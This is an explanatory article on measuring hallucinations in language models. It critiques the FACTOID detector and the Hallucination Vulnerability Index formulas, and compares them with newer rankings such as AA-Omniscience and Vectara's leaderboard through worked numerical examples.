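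A detector's score is the intersection over union (IoU) of its spans and the annotator's: the number of characters both marked, divided by the number at least one marked. If the annotation is "Barack Obama" and the detector marks "President Barack Obama", the score is 12/22, or 0.55. The best detector in the PsiloQA paper, a network with 307 million parameters, scored 0.71 on the English test set after training on PsiloQA. The average IoU between three human annotators was 0.77 on a sample of 100.

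Detectors often perform worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) collects 6,461 human-annotated examples from six tasks, including summarisation, translation and question answering. A detector trained on RAGTruth, an annotated dataset, had a span F1 above 0.83 on RAGTruth's own summaries and answers, but between 0.32 and 0.44 on four other datasets of summaries and answers.

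A detector trained on PsiloQA scored 0.556 on one set of open questions but only 0.072 on questions that came with a document, where hallucinations are rare. Huang and Lane attribute the low score to the detector's training data, which they say makes it mark too much text as hallucinated. By their count, 96% of that data contains hallucinations, though figures from Rykov and colleagues imply about 80%. GPT-5-mini, a small general-purpose model from 2025, gave the most consistent results, using instructions and no special training. It averaged 0.498 over the six tasks when it reasoned before answering, compared with 0.518 for the RAGTruth detector.

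The FACTOID detector was trained on examples with swapped words, in a dataset where almost nine in ten pairs agree. If it behaves like the detectors in SHAM-Bench, it will do worse on real responses than on FACTOID pairs and miss many contradictions, though dice loss may reduce the number it misses.

Span scores also depend heavily on the metric. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, used 154 English answers that several people had annotated. They treated one person's spans as the detector's output and everything the others had marked as the reference. The average score was 0.07 with a metric that requires exact boundaries, 0.46 with IoU, and 0.75 with their own metric, which accepts any span inside the reference. Belikova and Rykov point out that a detector can get a perfect score on their metric by marking a single character in each reference span.

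The Obama sentence has the same ambiguity. FACTOID's labeled span is "Barack Obama", but an annotator could equally well mark "U.S. President". The two spans don't overlap, so a detector that chose "U.S. President" would score zero.

Even finding where a hallucination begins is difficult. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to find the first word or word fragment of each hallucination from the internal activations of the model that wrote the text. No classifier exceeded an F1 of 0.35 on any of the three models tested.

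Nobody outside the group seems to have tested the FACTOID detector. It is not among the seven methods in SHAM-Bench, and in April 2025 the group's Hugging Face page listed no public models. Another team rebuilding it from the paper would have to guess how the parts connect and how to weight the three losses.

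## Ranking language models with the automated index

Both versions of the FACTOID paper end with a ranking of 15 language models by how much they hallucinate. Rawte and colleagues calculate the ranking from the detector's output, whereas their earlier index depended on human annotation.

### The 2023 index

The group introduced the Hallucination Vulnerability Index (HVI) in the same 2023 paper as HILT. Each model gets a score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more hallucination. Rawte and colleagues wanted policymakers to use it to judge the risks of particular models, at a time when the United States and the European Union were drafting rules for AI. The formula is

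$$\text{HVI}_x = \frac{100}{2U}\left[\sum_{x=1}^{U}(N(x)-N(\text{EFM}))(1-P(\text{EFM})+\delta_1)+(N(x)-N(\text{ESL}))(1-P(\text{ESL})+\delta_2)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the total number of sentences and $N(x)$ is the number of hallucinated sentences from model $x$. EFM ("extrinsic factual mirage") is a false statement in response to a true prompt, and ESL ("extrinsic silver lining") is a detailed false story in response to a false prompt. The paper doesn't define $P$, but it's presumably the share of hallucinations of that kind. Dividing by 2 averages the two halves of the formula, and the adjustments $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ start at zero.

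The formula has two problems. First, it adds up $N(x)$ $U$ times even though $N(x)$ is already a total, which is probably just a notation error. Second, the FACTOID paper says the index leaves out intrinsic hallucinations, the milder kind, but the formula subtracts the extrinsic ones from the total, which leaves the intrinsic ones in.

Suppose two models each write 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are hallucinated. The first model's hallucinations are all intrinsic, and the second's are all extrinsic, split evenly between the two extrinsic kinds. Without the summation sign, and with both adjustments at zero, the first model scores 10 and the second scores 2.5. The model with the more serious errors gets the better score, so either the printed formula contains a mistake or the index doesn't measure what it is meant to.

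The 2023 paper also compares HVI with a Stanford scorecard on how well AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It notes that people assign the Stanford scores by hand, "while HVI is auto-computable". A program can calculate HVI, but the counts it uses come from human annotators, and adding a model in the same way would mean annotating another 5,000 passages. The FACTOID papers acknowledge that the original index relied entirely on manual annotation.

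### Replacing the annotators

For the automated index, HVI_auto, Rawte and colleagues took 2,500 prompts from HILT and had the 15 models write text in response. The detector then looked for hallucinations in the text and sorted them into its four types. The score is a weighted count per sentence:

$$\text{HVI}_{\text{auto}} = \frac{100}{U}\sum_{x=1}^{U}\left(\delta_{BN}H_{BN}+\delta_{TI}H_{TI}+\delta_{IF}H_{IF}+\delta_{P}H_{P}\right)$$

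The subscripts stand for bothersome numbers, temporal issues, imaginary figures and places. Each $H$ is presumably 1 if the detector finds that type of error in sentence $x$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, and the detector finds 60 number errors, 40 time errors, 100 invented people and 50 wrong places, each in a different sentence. With all four weights at one, the sum is 250 and the score is 25, because the detector flagged 25% of the sentences.

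The automated index is much easier to understand than the 2023 formula, and it no longer rewards serious errors. But it measures something different, because it no longer separates true prompts from false ones or intrinsic hallucinations from extrinsic ones, and it no longer counts made-up quotations. Falcon, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), replaces GPT-3.

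Neither version specifies which documents the detector compared the generated text with. This matters because the verdict should be "neutral" if a model invents a local resident whom no document mentions, and the invention may then not count.

It is also unclear whether $U$ counts one model's sentences or all the models' sentences, since the authors define it as the number of sentences "in the corpus". Suppose one model writes 1,000 sentences with 250 errors and another writes 200 with 50 errors. If $U$ is each model's own total, both score 25. If $U$ is the combined total of 1,200, they score 20.8 and 4.2, and the second model does better only because it wrote less.

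### The adjusted weights

Rawte and colleagues first score every model with all weights set to one, then take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 15 scores. They then calculate a second round of scores using new weights "based on" $\mu \pm \text{rank}_x \times \sigma$.

The authors reason that two models with equally many hallucinations shouldn't rank the same if one makes far more errors about time. But if the totals are equal, the model with more time errors makes fewer errors of other kinds. It deserves a worse rank only if time errors do more harm, and the authors don't argue that they do.

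The description also omits details needed to reproduce the weights: whether rank 1 is the best or the worst model, when to add or subtract, and whether each error type has its own ranking. These choices can reverse the result. Suppose the first-round mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. Model A scores 30, the third highest, and model B scores 20, the third lowest. For simplicity, each model has the same weight for all four error types.

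If rank 1 is the best model and the sign is plus, A has rank 13 and a weight of 90, while B has rank 3 and a weight of 40. Their new scores are 2,700 and 800, so A still looks worse. If rank 1 is the worst model, the weights swap and the scores become 1,200 for A and 1,800 for B, so B looks worse even though it hallucinated less. With a minus sign, a model at rank 13 gets a weight of −40.

According to the 2024 version, the authors rank the results and scale them to between 0 and 100, using a method similar to z-scores or min-max normalisation. The 2025 version omits this explanation. Standard min-max normalisation would give the lowest model 0 and the highest 100, but the published scores run from 32 to 80, so the authors must have scaled them differently.

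The weights also make every score depend on the other models in the ranking. Adding a sixteenth model would change the mean, the standard deviation and some of the ranks, which would change the scores of the original 15. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' statement that HVI will be a uniform score for "all the present and future LLMs".

### The 2025 ranking

Rawte and colleagues give these scores and model sizes:

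| Model | Parameters | HVI_auto |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7 billion | 80 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 78 |
| Dolly | 12 billion | 77 |
| StableLM | 7 billion | 73 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 65 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 55 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 53 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 52 |
| MPT | 7 billion | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.7 trillion | 46 |
| XLNet | 340 million | 45 |
| Alpaca | 65 billion | 44 |
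| T5 | 11 billion | 33 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32 |

A score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of Falcon's sentences were false. The average score in the table is 56, whereas human annotators marked errors in only about a quarter of the sentences in HILT, which covers 14 of the same models and more types of error. Either the weights and rescaling greatly raised the scores, or the detector flagged far more sentences than people would.

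Surprisingly, GPT-4 scores slightly worse than XLNet, a 2019 model with 340 million parameters, even though GPT-4 was by far the strongest model on the list. T5 and T0 have the best scores, but these may not reflect their knowledge. T5's original training consisted largely of filling in missing pieces of text, so its response to a news tweet may be short or contain few facts that a document could contradict. The index doesn't measure whether a response is useful, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every prompt would have no errors.

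### Model size and human feedback

The FACTOID paper concludes from the ranking that "larger LLMs without RLHF" are prone to hallucination. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

The paper's table doesn't support this claim. The four highest scores belong to models with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, while OPT and BLOOM, which are more than ten times larger and were trained without human feedback, score in the middle. GPT-3.5 is about the same size as OPT and BLOOM, and OpenAI trained it with human feedback, but it scores 12 points worse than OPT.

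Without GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the rank correlation between size and score is about −0.16. A value of 1 would mean a larger model always scores worse, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. With only 13 models, a value this small is no evidence of an effect in either direction.

Some of the sizes are doubtful too. The 2025 table lists Alpaca at 65 billion parameters, but the 2023 paper used a version with 7 billion. With 7 billion, the correlation is −0.04. GPT-4 is listed at 170 trillion parameters in 2023 and 1.7 trillion in 2025, but OpenAI's report on the model gives no size. The 2023 paper lists its GPT-2 model as "gpt2", Hugging Face's name for the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters rather than 1.5 billion.

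The group was more cautious in 2023, when Rawte and colleagues wrote that model size and hallucination are "not necessarily" directly correlated, and that they had not extensively evaluated the effect of human feedback. The FACTOID papers repeat the conclusion without these caveats.

Separating the effects of size and training would require comparing versions of the same model that differ in only one of them. The closest comparison in the ranking is between LLaMA, which scored 65, and two models that other groups made from smaller versions of it, Vicuna (55) and Alpaca (44). Lower scores are better, so both did better than LLaMA, but they are smaller and also had extra training on conversations or instructions, and either difference could explain the result.

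The authors also report that larger models tend to invent people and make time errors more often. They report that XLNet and StableLM make unusually few number errors, but they can't explain why. Either pattern could come from the models or from the detector.

### How detector errors affect the ranking

Suppose the detector is right about 67% of sentences, both when they contain a hallucination and when they don't. This is roughly its average score on FACTOID, though that score probably covers only the contradictions. If a share $r$ of a model's sentences is really hallucinated, the measured share is

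$$m = 0.67r + 0.33(1-r) = 0.33 + 0.34r$$

The measured rate is the sum of the hallucinations that the detector catches and its false alarms. A model that hallucinates in 20% of its sentences gets a measured rate of 39.8%, and one that hallucinates in 40% gets 46.6%. The second model hallucinates twice as often, but its measured rate is less than 7 points higher. A model that never hallucinated would still have a measured rate of 33% because of false alarms.

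The order is still correct, and random variation is unlikely to change it. HILT passages average between six and seven sentences, so 2,500 prompts should give each model around 16,000 sentences, enough to measure a gap of 7 points reliably. If the authors had measured the detector's false alarm rate, one could also easily recover the true rates by solving the equation for $r$.

The ranking can be wrong when the detector's error rates differ between models. If its false-alarm rate on the better model is 42% instead of 33%, that model's measured hallucination rate rises from 39.8% to 47.0%, and it ranks below the worse one. Such a difference is plausible because models vary in style, and detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, as Huang and Lane found.

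The type of error also matters. If the FACTOID scores are the shares of contradictions that the detector catches, it catches 71% of place errors and 59% of time errors. If two models made 200 errors each, the detector would count 142 for a model that got only places wrong and 118 for one that got only times wrong.

Neither version of the FACTOID paper reports a comparison of HVI_auto with the hand-annotated index, although 14 of the 15 models appear in both indexes. Because the 2023 formula has problems, a better check would be to have people label a few hundred of the new sentences from each model and see whether the detector's counts rank the models in the same order as the raw annotations.

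### Hallucination rankings in 2026

The models in the FACTOID ranking date from 2019 to 2023, so it does not help in choosing a model today. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists two rankings that cover newer models: AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection. Both rankings have an explicit rule for refusals, which HVI_auto lacks.

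Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test what models know without documents or web search. They ask 6,000 difficult questions with short answers and tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A second language model grades the answers against a reference. With $c$ correct, $i$ incorrect and $p$ partially correct answers, and $a$ refusals, the score is

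$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A refusal therefore counts as zero. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 30. Its index is 30. If it guesses on those 30 and gets 5 right, its accuracy rises to 55%, but its index falls to 10. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among all responses that weren't fully correct. In this example, guessing raises that rate from 40% to 100%.

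The weakness, as Jackson and colleagues point out, is that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 in 2025. It would now be far behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads this version with an index of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index of only 46. This implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, for a hallucination rate of nearly 70%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

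Jackson and colleagues separated knowledge from guessing and found that, among models with publicly available weights, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less.

Vectara's leaderboard tests whether models' summaries are faithful to their source. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, and Vectara's own detector scores every summary between 0 and 1, counting anything below 0.5 as hallucinated. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles the model summarised as its "answer rate". If a model refuses 20 of 100 articles and hallucinates in 8 of the other 80 summaries, its hallucination rate is 10% and its answer rate is 80%. When Vectara introduced the current dataset, it kept models with answer rates below 95% out of its top-25 list so that they couldn't get onto it by refusing the hard articles.

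Vectara's ranking uses an automated detector for scoring, so it is open to the same kind of distortion as HVI_auto. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes one response, Vectara's FaithJudge, which uses a language model as the judge and gives it examples of human-annotated hallucinations.

General-purpose models can be good at detecting hallucinations. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models about his own life, so that he could recognize wrong answers, and then tested whether language models could spot the known hallucinations. The best reached an F1 of 0.93. One man's biography is a narrow test, and F1 is not the same as accuracy. But a detector that correctly classified 93% of hallucinated sentences and 93% of accurate ones would measure hallucination rates of 20% and 40% as 24.2% and 41.4%, preserving most of the difference between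 them.
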